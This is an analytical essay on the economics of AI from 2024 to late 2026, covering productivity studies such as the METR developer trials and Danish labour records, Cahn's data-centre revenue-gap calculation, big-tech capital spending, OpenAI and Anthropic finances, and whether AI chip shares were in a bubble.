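The trial was small and took place in a hard setting for AI, so it does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers knew them extremely well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The result is less surprising given the customer support study, in which the most experienced agents gained almost nothing. The gap between what people believed and what happened is probably the more important finding, because most of the national evidence on time savings is based on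 what people believe.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. This time, as METR (2026) reported in February, AI appeared to save time:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Same developers who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
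| New recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR also considered the estimates unreliable, mainly because AI had become too popular to test in this way. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which added to the problem.

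These problems probably made AI look less useful than it was, since the missing people and tasks were the ones that stood to gain most from it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore concluded that newer models brought "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't establish that, but developers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI, and it's hard to believe they would have done so if it slowed them down.

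The size of the gain is much less clear. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had made their work about twice as valuable by March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier. METR's own staff, who knew that workers' beliefs about the gain had earlier differed from the measured effect, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

Faster programmers don't necessarily make a faster team, either. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Some of the time saved writing code had become extra work for the people who had to check and fix it.

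### Denmark's missing pay rises

Denmark keeps unusually good records of people's jobs, hours and pay, so researchers can study AI's effects there without relying only on workers' opinions. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked these records to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as software development and journalism. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who had adopted chatbots and similar workers who had not, and made a similar comparison between workplaces.

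They found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving only 3% of their time on average, far less than in most of the trials. A later version of the study followed the workers for two years and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for heavy users, early adopters and workplaces that had invested substantially in AI.

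This is strong evidence against the idea that chatbots were already transforming the labour market. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because the records cover pay and hours, not output. A worker who saves an hour on a report might use it to improve the report, start another or take a break, and none of these would change that month's recorded hours or salary.

The March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that pay and hours had still not changed, but most employers in these occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and many workers had new tasks such as checking AI output. A Chicago Booth summary of the paper adds that workers who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, though too few had done so to change average earnings.

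### Did 95% of organisations get nothing from AI?

*The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project, said that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted statistic on the subject, though news reports often restated it as a claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. None of these was a random sample of companies. If the 5% success rate came from the 52 interviews, it represents two or three organisations. Even in a random sample of 52, three successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%.

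The 95% figure applied only to custom or specialised AI tools, and a tool counted as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone twenty minutes a day might easily fail this test, as might one that nobody had evaluated.

The report's own breakdown also contradicts the claim that 95% of pilots failed. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% without a successful tool had never run a pilot.

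General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed used their own AI tools for work, often without official approval. The NANDA project also develops technology for connecting AI agents, so it had a stake in the report's recommendation of tools that learn and remember.

The study is reasonable evidence that large companies struggled to put specialised AI tools into use in early 2025. It can't establish a precise failure rate, and it provides almost no evidence on whether ordinary chatbots helped their users.

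### How long should a useful tool take to show up?

Optimists have a plausible historical explanation for the weak results. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the central steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The economist Paul David pointed out in 1990 that these gains took until the 1920s to arrive, about four decades after the first power stations.

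In 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC, 25% of American workers used a computer at work, about the same share as used generative AI for work two years after ChatGPT's launch. American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. If AI followed the same timetable, a productivity boom would not arrive until the second half of the 2030s.

One reply is that nobody has to rebuild a factory to use ChatGPT. It runs on equipment people already own, costs little or nothing and takes instructions in plain English. Bick and colleagues found that 34% of adults used generative AI outside work in 2024, while 5% used a computer at home in 1984. A tool that spreads so easily should also produce benefits sooner.

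This reply is right about individuals. In the customer support study, for example, agents improved soon after getting the tool. It is less convincing for companies. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time won't speed up the deal if the contract then waits a week for approval. The new tasks in Danish workplaces suggest that some firms had begun to reorganise, but most American firms had not got far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

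Supporters of the lag argument can use it to excuse disappointing results for decades unless they say in advance what should improve first. The same is true of Rangan's argument that infrastructure comes before applications. Firms' own accounts from 2026 are encouraging. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that AI was helping firms in its region produce more with their existing staff. That would be a productivity gain if the firms were right about the cause.

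National statistics can't yet show whether AI has raised productivity. American workers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, an increase of about half a percentage point a year. Even if every hour saved became extra output, the gain would be hard to see, because American productivity growth often changes by more than a percentage point from one year to the next.

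### What low productivity says about capability

Sceptics in 2024 sometimes took the lack of a productivity boom as a sign that the models had stopped improving. The period from late 2024 to mid-2026 is a good test of that inference because the models clearly improved a lot. METR's time horizon for the best models rose from about 40 minutes to at least 12 hours.

Reported time savings per AI user barely changed, from about 4.5% of working hours in late 2024 to 4.8% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures divide the share of all hours saved by the share of workers using AI. Nearly all of the national increase in time saved therefore came from more people using AI. If savings per user hardly responded to the model improvements of 2025 and 2026, their low level in 2024 does not show that models had stopped improving.

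Several things could explain this. People who adopted AI later may have had less use for it, which would hide larger gains among the early users. Many people also kept asking for emails and summaries that the models of 2024 could already write. And the survey's highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week, so a programmer who saves five hours gives the same answer as one who saves twenty. In the Census Bureau's household survey, which used similar categories, 15% of recent users were already in the top category.

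Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far higher on programming tests than earlier models. But in METR's first trial, skilled developers took longer on their own projects when they could use it or its successor.

Low productivity is better evidence about how capable the models were than about how fast they were improving. A model that could do most office jobs cheaply and without supervision would have changed working hours, hiring or pay fairly quickly, even if most firms were slow to use it. The 2024 data are good evidence that no such model was on the market.

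## Was spending on AI running ahead of what AI could earn?

In 2024, investors had to judge whether tools with such modest effects on productivity could earn back the cost of the data centres that companies were building for them. Spending far exceeded revenue that year and still did at the end of 2026. Revenue had grown much faster than spending by then and covered a larger share of what the data centres needed to earn, but the shortfall in dollars had roughly tripled.

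### The $600 billion calculation

The best-known estimate of the gap comes from Cahn's June 2024 essay for Sequoia Capital. It takes three steps:

1. Forecasts had Nvidia selling chips at a rate of about $150 billion a year.
2. Chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. Doubling Nvidia's sales therefore gives a total cost of $300 billion.
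3. The businesses that use the computing power have to make money too. At a gross margin of 50%, their sales must be twice what they pay for computing, or $600 billion.

Cahn then subtracted generous guesses at AI revenue. He assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and that six other companies, including Oracle and Tencent, would each earn $5 billion, for a total of $70 billion. After allowing for a few more companies, he found a $500 billion shortfall. OpenAI, which had by far the largest share of actual AI revenue, was earning $3.4 billion a year.

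The $600 billion is what one year's worth of data centres must bring in over their working lives. People often misread it as an annual shortfall, and Cahn's essay encouraged this by subtracting a single year's revenue from it. If the equipment lasts six years, one year's purchases need to bring in only $100 billion a year. That is about the annual revenue Cahn had assumed, so by his own guesses there was no shortfall in the first year.

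If companies kept buying equipment at a constant rate, however, the requirement would grow to $200 billion in the second year and $600 billion in the sixth, when six years' worth of equipment would be running at once. The annual reading is correct for the sixth year, but it was premature in 2024.

The result also depends heavily on the margin and on how long the chips last. The revenue needed is the cost divided by (1 − margin), so a $300 billion cost gives these figures:

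| Gross margin | Lifetime revenue needed | Per year over six years | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $429 billion | $71 billion | $143 billion |
| 50% | $600 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| 70% | $1,000 billion | $167 billion | $333 billion |

The highest annual figure is nearly five times the lowest, and none of the assumptions behind them is absurd. Google writes off its servers over six years, while Cahn doubted that chips would hold their value for even three or four. The calculation also includes only one profit margin, although a business that sells an AI product usually gets its Nvidia computing power through a cloud company, which has a margin of its own. With margins of 30% for the cloud company and 50% for the AI business, the lifetime requirement would be $857 billion. Cahn's method gives the rough size of the problem, but it can't show whether a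 particular year's spending will pay off.

### Why data centres are not like railways

When Cahn published the first version of the calculation in September 2023, some readers objected that buying chips was like building railways, and that the trains and destinations would come later. Cahn mostly agreed, but thought data centres were a worse investment than railways in two ways.

One was pricing power. A company that owns the tracks between San Francisco and Los Angeles can charge a good price, because there is only room for so many tracks. Computing power sold by the hour is much closer to a commodity, and new cloud companies kept entering the market. In businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, competition tends to push prices down towards the running costs, so that owners never recover what they paid for the equipment.

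The other was depreciation. Railway tracks stay useful for decades, while chips soon become outdated. Nvidia had announced that its next chip, the B100, would offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money, which would halve the price of computing. Anyone who had bought the older H100 at full price would then have to compete with rivals who had paid half as much for the same computing power. Cahn expected investors to bear most of the harm and startups to benefit from cheap computing.

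The argument about pricing power has not held up so far. In mid-2024 Cahn reported that the chip shortage was over and stockpiles were growing, and he expected a reset once the stockpiles were large enough to reduce demand. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply. That summer Anthropic paid far more for capacity at short notice than under its long-term contracts.

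A shortage also delays any test of the depreciation argument, because even outdated chips can earn money when customers cannot get enough computing power. Owners who built at 2026 prices, after memory and construction costs had risen sharply, have the most to lose from a future glut.

### Covello's case and the replies to it

Covello could see no trillion-dollar problem for AI to solve, and he doubted that AI's costs would fall far enough to help. He called the standard claim that technology always gets cheaper "revisionist history". In his interview for Nathan and Grimberg's report, he argued that computer chips had become cheaper because competitors such as AMD forced Intel to cut its costs. Nvidia had no comparable rival, although other chip companies had been trying to overtake it for ten years. He gave the example of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Over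 twenty years, the price of its machines had risen from tens of millions of dollars to, in some cases, hundreds of millions.

Covello was wrong about the cost of using AI. The price of a given level of performance fell at least ninefold a year on the benchmarks that Epoch AI studied. He had reasoned from the price of chips, but smaller models and better software can make an answer cheaper whatever Nvidia charges. He was right, though, that Nvidia would be hard to dislodge. His point that competition would wipe out any savings from AI is also sound, but it applies more to AI's customers than to its sellers, who still get paid when a company buys AI just to keep up with its rivals.

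Sheridan replied that the dollar amounts were misleading and that spending should be measured against revenue. Cloud companies were putting a little over 30% of their cloud revenue into capital spending, and he judged that the technology industry as a whole was spending about the same share of revenue as in earlier cycles.

That reassurance no longer holds. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 167% of its cloud revenue and 40% of all its revenue. Microsoft's was $39.4 billion, or 62% of its cloud revenue. These ratios use results reported in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期* (罗, 2026). They are only roughly comparable with Sheridan's, since Google also builds data centres for search and its own models, but that cannot explain such a large change.

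Rangan replied that the companies spending on AI were rich incumbents with cheap capital and millions of existing customers. In the late 1990s, by contrast, companies without the money or reputation to succeed had built a great deal of capacity that nobody used. He said the incumbents' finance chiefs were watching costs "like a hawk" and would slow spending if returns disappointed. He thought failure would cost these companies tens of billions of dollars, which they could afford.

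### What the big four spent

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have since nearly tripled their capital spending. The figures for 2023 and 2025 are approximate totals from the companies' results. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the 2026 forecast and the comparison that implies the 2024 total. The last column shows Cahn's estimates of the lifetime revenue needed to justify a year's spending.

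| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Cahn's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $150 billion | $200 billion (September) |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | $600 billion (June) |
| 2025 | about $410 billion | $840 billion (June) |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (forecast) | $1.5 trillion (July) |

Cahn's *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026) points out that doubling the big companies' data centre spending gives about the same answer as starting from Nvidia's sales. The table shows the same agreement from 2024 onwards, though the two methods are not independent, because these companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. The companies' spending totals include some that has little to do with AI, and about a third of Amazon's in the third quarter of 2026 was outside its cloud business. Nvidia's sales leave out the chips that Google and others design for themselves.

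The companies could still afford all this in 2026, but with much less to spare. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and capital spending, fell 70% in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Capital spending was the main cause of Google's negative figure, though a European fine and a large purchase of stock contributed. Rangan's point about rich incumbents, which was a good one in 2024, was therefore weaker by 2026.

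Alphabet, Google's parent, argues the investment is already paying off. In April 2026 its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, pointed to 63% growth in cloud revenue and a $462 billion backlog of cloud orders, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter the cloud business was growing at 103% a year and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion of revenue.

Those profits are real, but they do not yet reflect most of the cost of the recent spending. A company pays for a server when it buys it, but spreads the cost over the server's expected life when calculating profit. Google expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If 65% of that goes on servers and network equipment, the same share as in the third quarter, spreading the cost over six years would reduce profit by about $5.4 billion a quarter. If the equipment lasted only three years, the reduction would be $10.8 billion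 a quarter, nearly as much as the cloud business's profit, although other parts of Google would bear some of it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

Cloud revenue is also an unreliable guide to demand from end customers, because some of it comes from AI companies funded by investors. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud. Cahn's test depends on what users of AI pay, and the accounts of the two largest independent labs are the best evidence of that.

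| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.35 | $1.03 |

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The company spent $34 billion in 2025, leaving an operating loss of about $21 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a larger loss of $38.5 billion, which also includes items outside the company's operations.

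OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its costs grew faster than it had planned. It expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than its earlier forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). It forecast that in 2027 its revenue would triple to $105 billion and it would still burn $40 billion.

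Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. Its revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter before returning to a loss in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, the company would have made a profit.

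Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The company had to record the charge because notes it had issued, which convert into shares, had risen in value. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company is profitable and has spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, since it still had $131 billion.

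Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over two decades, this would be about $45 billion a year, well below the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the third quarter. The danger is that revenue could fall while the commitments stay largely fixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

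### Closer to paying off, or further away?

In 2026 Covello said that returns had moved "further away" over the previous two years. His main evidence was that chipmakers were making nearly all the money. In his 16 years covering semiconductor companies, they had always done well when their customers did well, but now they were thriving at their customers' expense. Goldman Sachs' *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) quotes him calling the situation "unprecedented and unsustainable". He thought better models would not fix it, because disorganised data and the use of expensive models for simple jobs were holding businesses back.

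In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* still contrasted revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year with trillions in planned investment. By July 2026 he was somewhat more hopeful. He thought that coding had opened a clearer path to earning back the cost of data centres, and that everyone should "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth. He did not withdraw the calculation, and he estimated that everything built since ChatGPT's launch would need to bring in roughly $3 trillion in revenue over its lifetime.

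Cahn's own figures show how both men could be right. Spreading each year's requirement over six years, and comparing the total with the revenue of the leading labs, gives the following:

| | June 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed per year | $133 billion | $500 billion |
| Annual rate of revenue | $3.4 billion (OpenAI) | $108 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share covered | 3% | 22% |
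| Shortfall per year | $130 billion | $392 billion |

The table supports both Cahn's optimism (the share covered) and Covello's pessimism (the shortfall). The true share is higher in both periods, because the table leaves out AI products from Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies, as well as Meta's gains from better-targeted advertising. But OpenAI's margins are far below those that Cahn's method assumes, so less of its revenue goes towards repaying the data centres than the table implies.

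Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, which would raise the revenue needed to about $830 billion a year. OpenAI would supply about an eighth of that if it met its forecast for the year. Covello's colleague George Lee said on the Goldman Sachs podcast that total spending would reach $7–8 trillion. He said that taking over the profits of existing industries would not be enough to repay it, and that AI would have to create new kinds of economic activity. He was somewhat reassured that AI companies had earned as much revenue in three years as cloud companies had in 15 or more.

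Covello's test is that AI will fulfil its promise if businesses make or save money by using it. If people are still saying in mid-2028 that it is early, he thinks there may be a problem. The test is reasonable, but he has moved the date before. He also admits he was wrong to predict that the big cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged for long enough. He was closer to the truth in his published 2024 interview, where he expected companies to keep spending for as long as corporate profits held up.

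Cahn has set no deadline, but his arithmetic implies that the data centres of 2024 must bring in about $600 billion from customers by around 2030, if their equipment lasts six years. If they bring in that much, he will be wrong about the investors' losses. He will be wrong about pricing power if computing stays scarce enough for cloud companies to keep charging well above their running costs.

Rangan also expected companies to slow their spending if returns disappointed. They had not done so by late 2026. If the spending turns out to have been a mistake, the loss will far exceed the tens of billions he had in mind.

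## Were AI shares in a bubble?

In the autumn of 2026, many investors who thought companies were overspending on AI sold their shares. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value in two months, but they were still far above their mid-2024 prices. Nvidia's earnings had also grown much faster than was needed to justify its 2024 share price, so Nvidia, the share at the centre of the argument, was probably not overpriced in mid-2024. It is harder to say whether AI shares were overpriced at their peak in October 2026, because that depends on how long Nvidia's customers can keep spending.

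### Three things people mean by a bubble

Economists usually use "bubble" to mean overpricing, in which buyers pay more for a company's shares than its future earnings can justify, given what they could reasonably have known at the time. Newspapers often use the word for any boom that ends in a crash. It can also mean overbuilding, in which companies build more railways or data centres than customers will pay to use.

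Any of these can happen without the others. American shares fell by a third in early 2020 because of the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence that earlier buyers had overpaid. A company can also use its own profits to build too much while its shares stay cheap.

A crash does not prove that the earlier price was unreasonable. Suppose a share will be worth $200 if customers find profitable uses for AI and $50 if they don't, and each outcome is equally likely. Ignoring interest, a reasonable price is $125, yet half the time the share will then fall 60%. A price of $180 would be too high, but someone who paid it would still make money half the time.

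The economists Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You found 40 cases since 1926 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by a wide margin. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. Chip shares more than doubled in the two years to October 2026, so on this record their chance of such a fall was about even. But average returns after such rises were not unusually poor, because shares in the industries that didn't crash often kept rising.

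### How much growth does a high price need?

Overpricing is easier to judge after working out what a price assumes. A share's price-to-earnings ratio is its price divided by the company's yearly earnings per share. Take a share that costs $40 and earns $1, a ratio of 40, and suppose the buyer wants a return of 10% a year. Ignoring dividends, the share must cost $64.42 in five years. By then the company will probably be growing more slowly, so suppose investors pay only 20 times earnings. The company must then earn $3.22 a share, which takes growth of about 26% a year. In general:

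growth needed = 1.10 × (ratio now / ratio in five years)^(1/5) − 1

If investors still pay 30 times earnings after five years, the company needs to grow about 17% a year, but if they pay 15 times earnings, it needs to grow 34% a year.

The table shows the same test, with a final ratio of 20, for Nvidia and Cisco. Cisco made the equipment that carried internet traffic and was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000.

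| Share | Price-to-earnings ratio | Growth needed per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | about 200 | 74% | 19% over five years |
| Nvidia, end of June 2024 | 69 | 41% | 85% over two and a half years |
| Nvidia, end of 2024 | 51 | 33% | 79% over two years |
| Nvidia, 6 October 2026 | 34 | 22% | – |
| Nvidia, 4 December 2026 | 16.5 | 6% | – |

Cisco's earnings grew by a strong 19% a year, but that was far from enough for investors who had bought at the 2000 peak. The shares lost almost 90% of their value by October 2002 and did not regain that peak until December 2025.

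Nvidia has done far better than its mid-2024 price required. It had earned $1.80 a share over the four quarters to April 2024, and needed to earn about $9.95 a year by mid-2029 to pass the test. Over the four quarters to October 2026, it earned $8.39 (Phillips 2026, *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*). In the last of those quarters it earned $2.68, already $10.72 at a yearly rate. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue for that quarter was $115.8 billion, up from $26 billion in the spring of 2024.

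Those earnings have to last until 2029, and an equipment maker's sales can fall quickly. Cisco's quarterly revenue fell 30% between January and April 2001, when its customers stopped building networks. Nvidia's earnings come from other companies' capital spending, which, as the previous section showed, still far exceeded what companies earned from AI. If those customers have overbuilt, Nvidia's profits are temporarily high and its shares look cheaper than they are. Halving its earnings would double the December 2026 price-to-earnings ratio to 33.

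On 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares closed at 15 times earnings, their lowest ratio since at least 2014. The median over that period was 45. A ratio that low suggests overpricing only if earnings are about to fall. Phillips thinks it means that investors expect Nvidia's profit growth to be nearly over.

### What investors thought in 2024

Professional investors were divided in 2024 over whether AI shares were in a bubble. In March, 40% of the fund managers in Bank of America's monthly survey said they already were, while 45% disagreed. In July, 71% said buying shares in the seven largest American technology companies was the market's most crowded trade, meaning the one too many people had already made.

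The harshest criticism came from Elliott Management, a hedge fund that managed about $70 billion. The Financial Times reported on 2 August that Elliott had told clients in a letter that Nvidia was in "bubble land" and that AI was "overhyped". Elliott argued that many supposed uses of AI would never work properly or save money, and it doubted that big technology companies would keep buying so many of Nvidia's chips. It said that poor results from Nvidia could end investors' enthusiasm. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has more than quadrupled since spring 2024, so Elliott was wrong about chip purchases, at least for the following two years.

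Meta's shares fell 11% in a day in April 2024, after the company raised its planned capital spending to $35–40 billion and said its AI investments would take years to pay off. Eric Sheridan, the Goldman Sachs internet analyst, told Nathan and Grimberg that investors were punishing companies that could not connect their AI spending to revenue, which he saw as a healthy difference from the dot-com boom. Three months later, Meta raised the lower end of its spending range again but also reported strong advertising sales, and its shares rose about 5%. The rise fits Sheridan's explanation better than the idea that investors disliked spending itself.

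Other falls had more than one plausible cause. When shares in Salesforce, a business software company, had their worst day since the mid-2000s, Jim Covello, the sceptic at Goldman Sachs, blamed heavy AI spending that had brought in little revenue. His colleague Kash Rangan thought high interest rates were at least partly responsible for weak forecasts across the industry.

Higher interest rates can make AI shares fall sharply even if investors' expectations of the technology don't change. If investors want a return of 12% a year instead of 10%, a share they expect to sell at a given price in five years is worth about 9% less today. If higher rates also cut the price-to-earnings ratio at the time of sale from 20 to 16, today's value falls by about 27% in total.

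### The sell-off of August 2024

On 5 August 2024, three days after the report of Elliott's letter, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 3.4% and Nvidia fell 6.4%. The timing made this look like a reaction to doubts about AI, but doubts about chatbots can't explain why Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% on the same day, its worst fall since 1987.

The main causes were the rising yen and fear of an American recession. Many investors had borrowed yen at very low interest rates to buy higher-yielding assets abroad. The yen was already rising when the Bank of Japan raised rates on 31 July, and those debts became more expensive to repay. An investor who borrowed ¥16 billion at 160 yen to the dollar got $100 million, but needed about $113 million to repay it at 142. Many investors sold whatever they could. A weak American jobs report on 2 August added to the selling.

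AI played a smaller part in the fall on 5 August. The weekend before, The Information had reported that a design flaw would delay Nvidia's next chip. Doubts about AI had also contributed to a 3.6% fall in the Nasdaq one day in July, after Google's parent company spent more than analysts expected, although disappointing profits at Tesla were another cause. The Nasdaq regained its level from before 5 August within about a week, which is much easier to explain if investors' debts caused the fall, rather than doubts about AI's long-term prospects.

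Sung Cho, a portfolio manager Goldman Sachs interviewed that summer, expected the return on AI spending to decide the direction of markets over the next six to twelve months. Instead, the yen and American tariffs caused the two largest falls in that period. In April 2025 the Nasdaq lost 11% in two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most US trading partners. Neither fall is good evidence that AI shares had been in a bubble.

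### Why good news about AI sank AI shares

The fall on 27 January 2025 was a reaction to progress in AI. A week earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or about $589 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The PHLX Semiconductor index, the main index of American chip shares, fell 9%, while Apple and Meta rose.

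When a good model needs fewer chips, AI becomes cheaper and people use it more. AI companies therefore won't necessarily buy fewer chips, as investors feared they would. If each task needs a tenth as much computing, total demand for computing falls only if people use AI for less than ten times as many tasks. Nvidia's revenue nearly tripled between the quarter that ended that month and the one that ended in October 2026, so the growth in use more than made up for any fall in the computing needed per task.

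The timing also gives reason to doubt how carefully investors priced AI shares. DeepSeek published V3, the model R1 was built on, and its low training cost on 26 December. Nvidia's shares did not plunge until a month later, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. Either investors missed an important fact for weeks, or they overreacted once it was widely discussed.

The episode also shows why share prices are a poor measure of AI progress. A chipmaker's share price depends on how many chips it will sell and at what profit, not only on how capable models are. Faster progress can therefore lower the price, and a fall in AI shares does not mean that AI has stalled.

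### The fall of autumn 2026

By October 2025, 54% of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey thought AI shares were in a bubble. AI shares kept rising for most of the following year. The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then began to fall. Its 5.5% drop on 5 November was its largest in one day since the tariff announcement and left it almost 12% below the record. The chip index fell 12% that day, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

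The immediate cause of the fall was the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections two days earlier. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to voters' rejection of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028.

Fear of a shortage of new data centres is almost the opposite of fear of overbuilding. A shortage hurts companies that sell chips, but it makes existing computing power scarcer and more valuable. The size of the losses fits this explanation. AMD, which sells chips, fell 17%, while Amazon and Google's parent, which already own huge numbers of data centres, fell 2.2% each.

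Financing was a second cause. Small cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius borrow heavily to buy AI chips that they rent out. Interest rates had risen late in the summer. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes worries about whether these companies could keep raising money. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value since 6 October.

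The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reflected those worries, reaching a record of about 1,268 basis points, or roughly $127,000 a year to insure $1 million of debt for five years. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, this price implies about a one-in-five chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk, but investors still thought CoreWeave might fail.

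Chip shares fell more than 10% in both October and November, the first consecutive monthly falls of that size since 2008, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). Nvidia fell much further than chip shares overall, closing on 20 November 48% below its October record. Three days earlier, it had announced that its revenue had doubled in a year.

Many of Nvidia's troubles were specific to the company. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November and later returned. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that chip shares soared on news of his return and lost most of the gain the next day. On 4 December Nvidia delayed a quarterly filing because of weaknesses in its financial controls. Regulators were also examining its accounting, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed*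 (2026). One analyst took the filing as a sign that the company had not misstated its results. Even so, investors who doubt a company's accounts will pay less for the same reported earnings, whatever the prospects for AI.

AI shares fell again on the day of the delayed filing. Higher interest rates were not to blame this time, because a weak jobs report had pushed bond yields down, which normally helps shares. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that technology shares fell more than 3.8% while most others held up better. Besides Nvidia's filing, investors were reacting to news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter.

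The OpenAI news is the most worrying for anyone who thinks share prices had been reasonable, because it concerns customer demand. But it covers only one company, whose rivals had been gaining customers. It also doesn't show that AI progress had slowed, and METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests the opposite.

### What buyers have gained or lost

The table shows how much each investment had gained or lost by the close on 4 December 2026, leaving out dividends.

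| Bought on | Nasdaq Composite | Chip index | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2024 | +36% | about +72% | about +12% |
| 31 December 2024 | +25% | about +89% | about +3% |
| 6 October 2026 | about −12% | – | about −43% |

The chip index figures assume a level of about 9,400. *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the index at 9,627 on 2 December, and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it passed 10,000 the next day before dropping. Nvidia's price of about $139 is an estimate based on the midday price in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%* (Faisal, 2026) and the percentage fall at the close.

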